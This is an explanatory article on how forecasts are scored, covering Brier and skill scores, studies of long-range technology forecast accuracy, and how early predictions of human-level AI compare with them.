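# The accuracy of AI timeline forecasts compared with other technology forecasts

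## What is an AI timeline forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some capability. It can be a single date, a range of years, or a probability that AI will reach the capability by a given year. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and over the same decades people have predicted dates for Moon landings, computer chips and electric cars. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the early AI record for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He did so partly because he had encountered the view that the field always promises too much and that its current forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Testing that view against other technologies requires comparable forecasts for AI and for those technologies, and a way to score them.

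### Four kinds of forecast

The most ambitious forecasts are about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the work people can do. In one of the most quoted, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant quite that much, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep an advantage. The nearest counterpart outside AI is something like the war on cancer that President Nixon declared in 1971, which the AI researcher Peter Norvig mentions alongside Simon's early claims (Norvig (2011), in *The Machine Age*). Conquering cancer and matching human abilities each involve many separate problems, and people may never all agree that either has been achieved. The pledge Norvig quotes also set no deadline, so we can't measure how late it is.

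A milestone forecast names one specific, checkable achievement. The standard AI example is Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion. A good counterpart is President Kennedy's 1961 promise to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, which was fulfilled in July 1969. Unlike Simon, Kennedy could use government funding to help make his forecast come true.

Other forecasts concern a measured quantity, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports how well successive large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predicted real events. If their scores continue along a straight line, the models will match superforecasters (people chosen for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions) on questions of that type before May 2027. In 1965, Gordon Moore similarly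 extended a few years of data on computer chips to forecast that a chip would have about 65,000 components by 1975.

Finally, adoption forecasts concern how far a technology will spread through the economy. A forecaster who is right about what a machine will be able to do can still be badly wrong about how many people will use it. Simon's 1960 passage also includes an adoption forecast. He expected that by about 1980 people would be "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations and somewhat more involved in maintaining the systems that did it. A comparable example for another technology is President Obama's 2011 goal of a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015. Electric cars already existed, so the uncertainty was about prices, charging points and buyers.

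### Simon's chess forecast

The chess forecast is a convenient example of scoring because it has a deadline and a more or less known outcome. Simon made it on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They forecast that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives the full wording.

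The forecast therefore fell due in 1967, and no computer was close. The event came on 11 May 1997, the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* records, when the IBM machine Deep Blue won a six-game match against the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov. The score was 3.5 to 2.5, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The signed error of a forecast is the year in which the event happened minus the year forecast:

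signed error = 1997 − 1967 = +30 years

A positive signed error means that the forecast was too early. The miss can also be expressed as a ratio. The horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it names, was ten years for Simon's forecast, and the actual wait was forty. Simon reportedly said that he was off by a factor of four (*A Prediction Ahead of its Time*). The choice of measure matters when horizons differ. If someone forecasts an event in one year and it happens in four, the forecast is also off by a factor of four, but the signed error is three years rather than thirty.

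Not everyone accepted 1997 as the year. The match was not for a title. In a mailing list post that October, Crocker (1997) argued that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship cycle, because its makers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. If he is right, the signed error is larger than 30 years.

The hit rate, a cruder measure, is the share of settled forecasts (those whose outcome is known) that a judge counts as correct under a stated rule. The chess forecast is a miss if the rule requires the event to happen by the deadline, but a hit if the event only has to happen eventually. In an email exchange, Simon called the 1957 forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

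He had made four forecasts, and the other three show that it can be unclear whether a forecast has been settled. One was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, suggests the Robbins problem as a candidate, a question from the 1930s that software at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. But a human had posed the problem, so it is arguable whether the software "discovered" the theorem. Another forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements, which the same post calls hard to assess. The last concerned music that critics would accept as having real aesthetic value, and whether it has come true depends on which critics one asks.

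Rain forecasts have clearer outcomes, but "hit rate" is ambiguous there too. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization guide to checking weather forecasts, uses an invented year as an example. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them. It also rains on 23 days that were forecast to be dry, and the other 222 dry forecasts are correct. Overall, 83% of the forecasts are right, but only 68% of the rain forecasts are. Meteorologists use "hit rate" for a third figure, the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, which is 78%. Hit rates for collections of technology forecasts are probably most like the 68% figure, because people tend to publish what they think will happen and not what they think won't, which is one of several selection effects that distort the record.

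To judge the 83%, we can compare it with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster has to beat to show any skill. It rained on 105 of the 365 days, so forecasting "dry" every day would have been right 71% of the time. Other common baselines are extending a trend and repeating the base rate, which is how often events of that sort normally happen.

### Calibration

Hit rates and signed errors suit forecasts that give a date. Forecasts that give probabilities have to be judged many at a time. A single outcome is weak evidence of accuracy, since an event with a 30% chance may well happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

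Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published an early check of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Among 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more, and after 7% of those that gave a chance below 20%. The forecasters could tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were much too high.

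A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful.

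### The Brier score

Brier's own proposal gives her credit for that. In its modern form, the score for N yes-or-no forecasts is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his original numbers are twice as large.) In the conclave, the uninformative forecaster scores 0.0099 and the informed one about 0.0085. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Picking probabilities at random averages 0.33, as Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, points out, so a person who guesses wildly does worse than one who admits to knowing nothing.

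Even a perfect forecaster cannot expect a score of 0 on uncertain events. Suppose an event really has probability p and the forecaster says p. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the squared error is p². The expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If an event has a 10% chance and the forecaster says so, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For an event with a 40% chance, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property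 strictly proper.

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event's probability, and it can be larger than the effect of differences in forecasting ability. A forecaster who says 40% for events that have a 10% chance is making a serious error, but their expected score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. That is still better than the 0.24 expected from a perfect forecaster on events that have a 40% chance. If AI questions have a worse average Brier score than, for example, election questions, the AI forecasters may be worse, or more of the AI questions may have had uncertain answers.

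The usual remedy is the skill score:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill score of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. The baseline needs to be chosen carefully.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Skill against always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
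| Says 10% about events with a 10% chance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Says 40% about events with a 40% chance | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Says 40% about events with a 10% chance | 0.18 | −1 | 0.28 |

The two perfectly calibrated forecasters both score 0 against the base rate, as they should, because every event in each one's set has the same chance, which leaves nothing to discern beyond the base rate. Scoring against the 50% rule makes the first look highly skilled, the second nearly useless, and even the badly mistaken forecaster somewhat skilled. Brier's paper includes an example with real skill, in which ten forecasts of rain score 0.19 on his doubled scale and repeating the base rate would have scored 0.42. The skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55.

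*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models against a baseline of this sort, a forecast that ignores the content of every question. Another approach is to estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the score. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, used such an adjusted Brier score as its official measure until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Neither method works well on a handful of questions. WMO warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples and that rarer events require more forecasts.

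The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of a date or a quantity. A spread of probability over future years implies a probability for each of a series of yes-or-no questions (will it happen by 2030, by 2031, by 2032?), and the CRPS adds up or averages the Brier scores of those answers. If the forecaster names one year with complete certainty and the yearly scores are added up, the CRPS is the number of years by which the forecast missed. Simon's chess forecast, read as a certain prediction of a single year, scores 30.

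### Too early, too late and wrong

The CRPS of 30 doesn't show whether the forecast was too early or too late. It would be the same if the computer had won thirty years before the predicted date. A hit rate doesn't register direction either. In his half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits that he expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue easily in 1997. He expected the computer's victory too late, while Simon had expected it too soon. A hit rate counts both forecasts as misses, which might suggest to readers that nobody can forecast computer chess or that everyone in the field is too optimistic, depending on what they already believed.

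To tell whether a group of forecasts leans one way or is merely scattered, we need to count how many were too early and how many too late, and measure the typical size of the miss. The average signed error is not enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel. One forecast ten years too early and another ten years too late have an average signed error of zero. If AI forecasters have usually been too early by a similar margin, a reader can add some years to the next forecast. If their errors scatter widely in both directions, adding years won't help, and the reader should widen the forecast's range instead.

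A forecast can be wrong about how something will happen as well as when. The Los Angeles Times (2005) considered Simon's thirty-year error in timing less important than his mistake about how computers would come to win at chess. IBM credits brute force for Deep Blue's win, since the machine evaluated 200 million positions a second. But Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued in 1997 that the machine's improvement since its defeat the year before came mostly from chess knowledge, because doubling its speed had let it look only a fraction of a move further ahead. The date of the match can't settle this dispute, which is about whether Simon understood the problem.

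A missed deadline also has no exact signed error if the predicted event still hasn't happened. Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" by 1980, and they still cannot do all of it. The forecast counts as a miss in any hit rate, but as of 2026 its signed error is known only to be at least +46 years. Statisticians call this censoring, and it affects nearly every early forecast of human-level AI.

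## How accurate have forecasts of other technologies been?

Censoring also affects forecasts of other technologies, but enough of the predicted events have happened for researchers to score large numbers of these forecasts. Published hit rates for long-range forecasts range from below 20% to above 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts as a hit.

### Hit rates for dated forecasts

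In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) scored forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the study for the Open Philanthropy Project, which picked 17 documents it considered relevant and rigorous. They include a 1964 report from the American research institute RAND, *Limits to Growth* (1972) and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990). The team dropped one document because it only quoted other people's forecasts.

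The team extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16, of which 761 were clear enough to check. They established what had happened for 435 of these. For the rest, they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. If forecasts that are hard to check are also more often wrong, the published hit rates are too high.

A forecast counted as a hit if the actual wait for the event was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the predicted wait. If someone said in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000, anything from 1997 to 2003 was a hit. Where the forecaster gave a range of years, the team used that range instead. Simon's chess forecast would be a miss, because the actual wait was four times the predicted one.

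By this rule, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) were hits, close to the rate of about 35% for all subjects together. There is no sign here that technology is unusually hard to forecast. Forecasts about population did slightly better (56 of 135, or 41%), as did those about natural resources (10 of 25, or 40%). Forecasts about energy (10 of 32, or 31%) and the environment (7 of 24, or 29%) did somewhat worse, and economic forecasts did worst (17 of 91, or 19%).

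The differences between forecasting methods look larger:

| Method | Hits | Forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several methods combined | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing (asking experts) | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Source analysis | 1 | 8 | 13% |

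Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. The difference between 48% for quantitative trend analysis and 16% for expert opinion would be too large to be luck if the forecasts were independent, but nearly all the expert forecasts come from the RAND report, by Gordon and Helmer. The comparison is therefore largely between that report and a few others. The 48% also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which scored 19 out of 28. The other two documents that used quantitative trend analysis scored a combined 19 out of 50, or 38%, the same as for models.

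The tables also appear to be inconsistent about Gordon and Helmer. One lists 11 hits out of 61 for their report, while the table of methods lists 10 out of 61 for expert sourcing. The difference may arise because, according to a footnote, one of the report's forecasts came from a scenario exercise and not from the expert panel. If that forecast was a hit, 11 is the right count for the document and 10 is the right count for the method. This would fit the scenario hits in the other documents, which add up to 39, one short of the 40 in the table. But the percentage printed beside the 11 is 16.4%, which is 10 out of 61, and an appendix lists 9 out of 61 for expert sourcing. The rate is between 15% and 18% on any of these counts, so the differences matter little.

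The forecasts' wording is a bigger source of doubt. The team recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. For example, Gordon and Helmer expected armies to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942. The checkers suspected they were misreading the forecast, since Gordon and Helmer presumably knew about bazookas.

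### What a guess would have scored

A hit rate of 37% may be better than it sounds, because a forecaster who aims at a window of a few years in a long future should expect to miss often. Mullins therefore built a baseline, the "uninformed guess". It assumes that the guesser picks a horizon at random between 1 and 36 years (the longest in the data) and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. The 59 is the sum of the longest horizon, 36 years, and the largest error left after the team removed twelve outliers, 23 years.

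For a horizon of t years, the window for a hit contains the forecast year itself plus 30% of t on each side, or 1 + 0.6t years in all. The chance that the event lands in it is

chance of a hit = (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

The average value of t between 1 and 36 is 18.5, so the guesser's average chance of being right is 12.1 ÷ 59, or about 21%. That chance would be 8% if the window were 10% either side instead of 30%, and 60% if it were 100% either side.

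This baseline overstates how well a random guesser would do, because it assumes the event will happen within the 59 years, and many of the events in the data had not happened when the team checked. It is also too easy to beat when forecasting something that grows smoothly, such as world population. Extending last year's growth rate works far better than picking a year at random, so a population forecaster who beats 21% hasn't shown much skill.

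Expert sourcing did not beat the guess in the study's figures, although the study's summary says that every method did. Without the outliers, experts scored 10 hits out of 58 (17%), compared with 21% for the guess. A statistical test couldn't rule out that experts were at least as good as guessing (p = 0.30), but that doesn't show that they were better. In the appendix, which keeps the outliers and counts 9 hits out of 61, the same test gives p = 0.04, which by the usual 5% standard would mean that these experts did worse than guessing.

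Under the 30% rule, the window for a hit widens with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to nine years either side for a thirty-year one. A guesser's chance of a hit therefore rises from 12% at 10 years to 38% at 36. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between shorter and longer horizons, even though longer forecasts are easier to hit by chance. The last column below applies the baseline formula to each group, assuming horizons within a group are evenly spread.

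| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | about 17% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | about 31% |

The forecasters' advantage over the guess shrinks from 22 percentage points to about 5 as the horizon lengthens, so their forecasts do seem to get worse even though the hit rate stays level. The errors in years are weak evidence of the same decline. The average miss was 3.3 years smaller in the shortest group than in the longest, but that difference could be due to chance. Fye (2013) also found that in an earlier set of technology forecasts, those with shorter horizons were more accurate.

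The rule may still be a good one, since a ratio may be the fairer measure of skill. But someone deciding when to build a factory cares about the error in years, so the thirty-year forecast is much less useful to them.

### Early and late errors

The study also reports that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Combining its figures for all methods gives an average signed error of about −1 year, compared with a typical miss in either direction of about six years. Expert forecasts were on average 6.3 years too late, while forecasts based on quantitative trends were on average 0.6 years too early. This evidence suggests that technology forecasters are not generally too optimistic, contrary to widespread belief.

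But these averages leave out the censored forecasts. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had a signed error. Most of the other 187 concern events that hadn't happened by the time of the check. (Some predicted that things would stay as they were, and if they didn't, the team didn't look for the year in which they changed.) If the forecasts of events that hadn't happened were counted as too early, the balance would shift towards optimism, perhaps by a lot.

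Some of the late errors are also doubtful. In nine of the twelve outliers, the event happened decades before the predicted date, and in several of those it happened before the forecast itself. For example, a 1964 forecast about air transport gave a date of 1984, but the checkers dated the event to 1942. The resulting signed error of −42 years is more likely due to vague wording than to excessive caution. The same problem probably affects the average for experts, which is based on only 19 forecasts, because several of these cases came from Gordon and Helmer's report.

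The finding that errors are balanced therefore applies to forecasts whose events have already happened. Comparing it with a list of AI forecasts that includes unfulfilled ones would not show that AI researchers are more optimistic than other forecasters.

### Why other studies report higher hit rates

Military technology seems at first to be much easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. They left out anything too vague to judge and kept 81 statements. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

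Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the statements, each assessing only those on subjects they knew. They scored each statement on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). They sometimes disagreed; for example, most accepted that a tank, gun or mortar could now operate without a crew, but one gave that forecast 0. In such cases Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best.

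The average score was 0.76. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were correct. If the score must be above 0.5, 59 (73%) were. A third measure counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to an area that is still a promising subject of research. This gives 89%, but a forecast can pass that test without the technology ever working. Their later paper, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), gives the accuracy as "76% or better". Forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about guns, armour and vehicles, a pattern Albright had also found in forecasts from 1967.

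These forecasters had an easier target. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a tested prototype, had the system on sale or was using it even experimentally. A technology that had arrived twenty years early still counted, as did one that no army had bought in quantity. The assessors gave their verdicts by 2018, before the deadline, so a few of the forecasts they judged wrong may since have come true.

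Kott and Perconti say their result is in line with one of the few other studies of very long horizons. In 1981, researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. But tossing a coin for each scenario would get nine right on average, and at least thirteen right about one time in twenty. The military study has no baseline, so it's hard to say how much of its 76% reflects foresight and how much reflects a choice of safe predictions.

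Japan has carried out a national Delphi study about every five years since 1971. Experts estimate when various developments will happen over roughly the next thirty years. They answer the same questionnaire twice, and see a summary of the group's first answers before giving their second. The first study had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. Panels of experts later judged that about 70% of the topics from the first five studies had come true at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The Institute for Future Engineering (2023) puts the figure at about two thirds.

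In the first and fifth surveys, most of the topics counted as realised "at least in part" had come true only partly. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the realisation rates, reports that twenty years after the first survey, 28% of its topics had fully come true and 36% partly. For the fifth, the figures were 10% and 58%. This doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting, because the topics also changed. The experts expected nearly a quarter of the first survey's topics to come true soon, compared with under 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use a technology, and panels often rate those as "partly" realised.

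The Japanese figures are also little help in judging timing, because the panels didn't compare predicted years with actual years, which were often hard to establish. Some forecasts were too early and others too late. The experts surveyed in 1992 expected a way to prevent cancers from spreading by 2007, and each new survey has postponed the date. The sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in their questionnaires. Yokoo blames the method for this miss, since a median answer hides the views of a minority who may have expected a breakthrough. Other forecasts failed because a better technology appeared. For example, experts in the fifth survey expected an international network using ISDN, a digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004.

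An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose that someone in 1990 predicted a technology for 2020. The three scoring rules would treat it as follows:

| What happens | Within 30% of the horizon | Ready by the deadline | Happened by the time of a later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives in 2000 | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| It arrives in 2018 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| It arrives in 2025 | Hit | Miss | Hit, if the review is late enough |
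| Only part of it ever works | Miss | Partial credit | Counts as partly realised |

The data that Mullins collected can be used to estimate how much the success rate depends on requiring forecasts to get the date roughly right. Of the 435 predicted events, 236 had a signed error and another 12 were outliers that had also happened. So 248 events, or 57%, happened at some point, compared with the 35% that happened inside the window. Dropping this requirement raises the success rate by more than half and brings it much closer to the Japanese figure, which also includes partial successes.

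The remaining differences could come from the choice of subjects, the wording of the forecasts or the judges, so they are little reason to think that military writers in the 1990s were twice as good as the forecasters Open Philanthropy selected. The 37% is the most relevant figure for AI forecasts that give a specific year, and the 76% is more relevant for forecasts that something will merely be possible by a given year.

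### Forecasts that state their uncertainty

None of these studies can show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because they score confident and hesitant forecasts the same way. Mullins treated "likely" as a prediction that something would happen and excluded anything the forecaster considered about as likely as not. Kott and Perconti deleted phrases such as "if sufficient progress is made".

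Research on the cost of technologies does better, because researchers can use yearly cost records to calculate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They started from the observation that the costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law, but with random deviations. In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K.

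A forecaster who knows only the past m yearly changes takes their average as the trend and extends it τ years into the future. There are two reasons why the forecast will be wrong. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, which adds τK² to the variance of the error. The estimated trend is also slightly off, because it includes the average of m past shocks, and that mistake is repeated every year. It adds τ²K²/m. The total is

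variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Take an invented technology with ten years of data and a K of 0.1, so that costs typically deviate from the trend by about 10% a year. One year ahead, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.105, and the actual cost will be within about 11% of the forecast roughly two thirds of the time. Ten years ahead, the same two-thirds range extends from about 36% below the forecast to 56% above it. Twenty years ahead, it runs from less than half the forecast to more than twice as much, and most of the uncertainty now comes from the estimate of the trend and not from new shocks. (The true ranges are a little wider, because K is an estimate too.)

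To test their formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what followed. The simplest version of the formula gave ranges that were too narrow, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Once they allowed for this, the forecast errors for very different technologies at different horizons fitted the predicted distribution well. This is decent evidence of calibration but not an independent test, because they chose the strength of the correlation between shocks partly to match those same errors. Their method also needs a long series of measurements, which exists for solar panels but not for a technology that hasn't been invented yet.

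Human experts have forecast technology costs less accurately than simple models. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng et al., 2021) covers six energy technologies for which researchers had earlier asked experts to estimate future costs, with ranges as well as central estimates. Meng and colleagues used four models to forecast the same costs, using only data from before the forecast date, and compared both sets of forecasts with the actual costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

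A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The experts were overconfident, like Brier's rain forecasters, and their ranges contained the 2019 cost much less often than the models' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer to the 2019 cost.

The experts were also consistently too pessimistic. Costs fell faster than they had predicted for almost all of the technologies, so cheap clean energy arrived earlier than they expected. The models underestimated the fall in costs too, but by less. Meng and colleagues think the models' error was probably due to government policies and market forces changing the energy sector in ways that couldn't be predicted from past data.

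## How did early predictions of human-level AI turn out?

Energy experts expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, but the best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early. It is less clear how typical the best-known forecasts were of the field, and whether AI experts made better forecasts than other people.

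### The famous forecasts

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources to read many early forecasts in context. The table lists the main ones he quotes from Simon, Marvin Minsky (another founder of the field), and the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good.

| Made | By | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 |
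| 1960 | Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that can tackle the most difficult problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" this century | 2000 |
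| 1967 | Minsky | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1992–1997, if a generation is 25–30 years |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |

Simon's forecast is the easiest to score because it has a single date. Minsky's are harder to score because in 1961 he wrote only that machines "may" surpass people, which nothing could strictly refute, and in 1967 he didn't say how long a generation was. Good was unusual in giving ranges, and the wait he expected grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

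The most extreme quotation from the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". A colleague who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotes were imaginary or out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky remembered agreeing at the time with a much vaguer estimate, "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it is from 1981.

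Muehlhauser puts the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973, and thinks people often exaggerate how optimistic researchers were. The vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about the timing. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more hopeful. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

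However, Shannon was the only sceptical AI scientist Muehlhauser could find from those years (Pierce said he was no expert on computers). McCarthy probably shared Simon's and Minsky's hopes. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. We can't tell from the publications what share of the field agreed with McCarthy.

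After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. Investors became excited about AI again in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from the years between 1971 and 1992.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

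Surveys are a better guide to the opinions of people who didn't volunteer a forecast. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at "adult human level". Sixty-three people answered it, according to Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*. They seem to have had only five options, with none between 20 and 50 years.

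| Answer | Share | Implied date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Too early |
| More than 20 and up to 50 years | 32% | By 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Correct |

(The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.)

The most popular answer was therefore right, but it had no upper limit, so it would have been right even if human-level AI never arrived. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, which was at least four years too early, compared with at least 46 years for Simon's forecast. The median is imprecise, because people who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. If the expectations of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the true median was about 42 years, or 2014.

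These answers were much less optimistic than the ones reported in *Life*. Darrach wrote that many other AI researchers found Minsky's timetable too optimistic, but commonly said "give us 15 years" themselves. Two years later, about three quarters of the people polled expected to wait more than 20 years. They were also no more optimistic than people in later surveys. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, published by AI Impacts, compares the poll with ten surveys taken since 2005. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI forecasts, and Grace wrote for it.) The 1972 median is the third longest wait of the eleven, and later medians were commonly 20 to 40 years.

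The poll doesn't show that Simon and Minsky were unusual in 1960, because by 1972 researchers had seen some 15 years of slow progress since the field began, and many of them may have started out as optimists. Some respondents worked only "close to" machine intelligence. The poll apparently had no question about how confident people were, so we can't use it to tell whether they were well calibrated. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record opinions.

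Still, the poll is better evidence than the quotations of what the field believed. It has 63 answers, while Grace counted only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the largest collection.

### Ninety-five forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. The best-known study of AI predictions, *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

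The forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, the stated year when a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance, and the median date for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjustment.

This rule is reasonable, but some of the dates depend heavily on it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be assigned dates 50 years apart, because the second phrase can be read as a range that starts now.

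Armstrong and Sotala found that the forecasts often differed by 50 years, and seven gave dates after 2100. Forecasters most often predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts they labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert (39%). They concluded that expert and non-expert forecasts were indistinguishable, and that both resembled the 15 forecasts that had already failed. They had expected this from research on expertise, because people become good at a task when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

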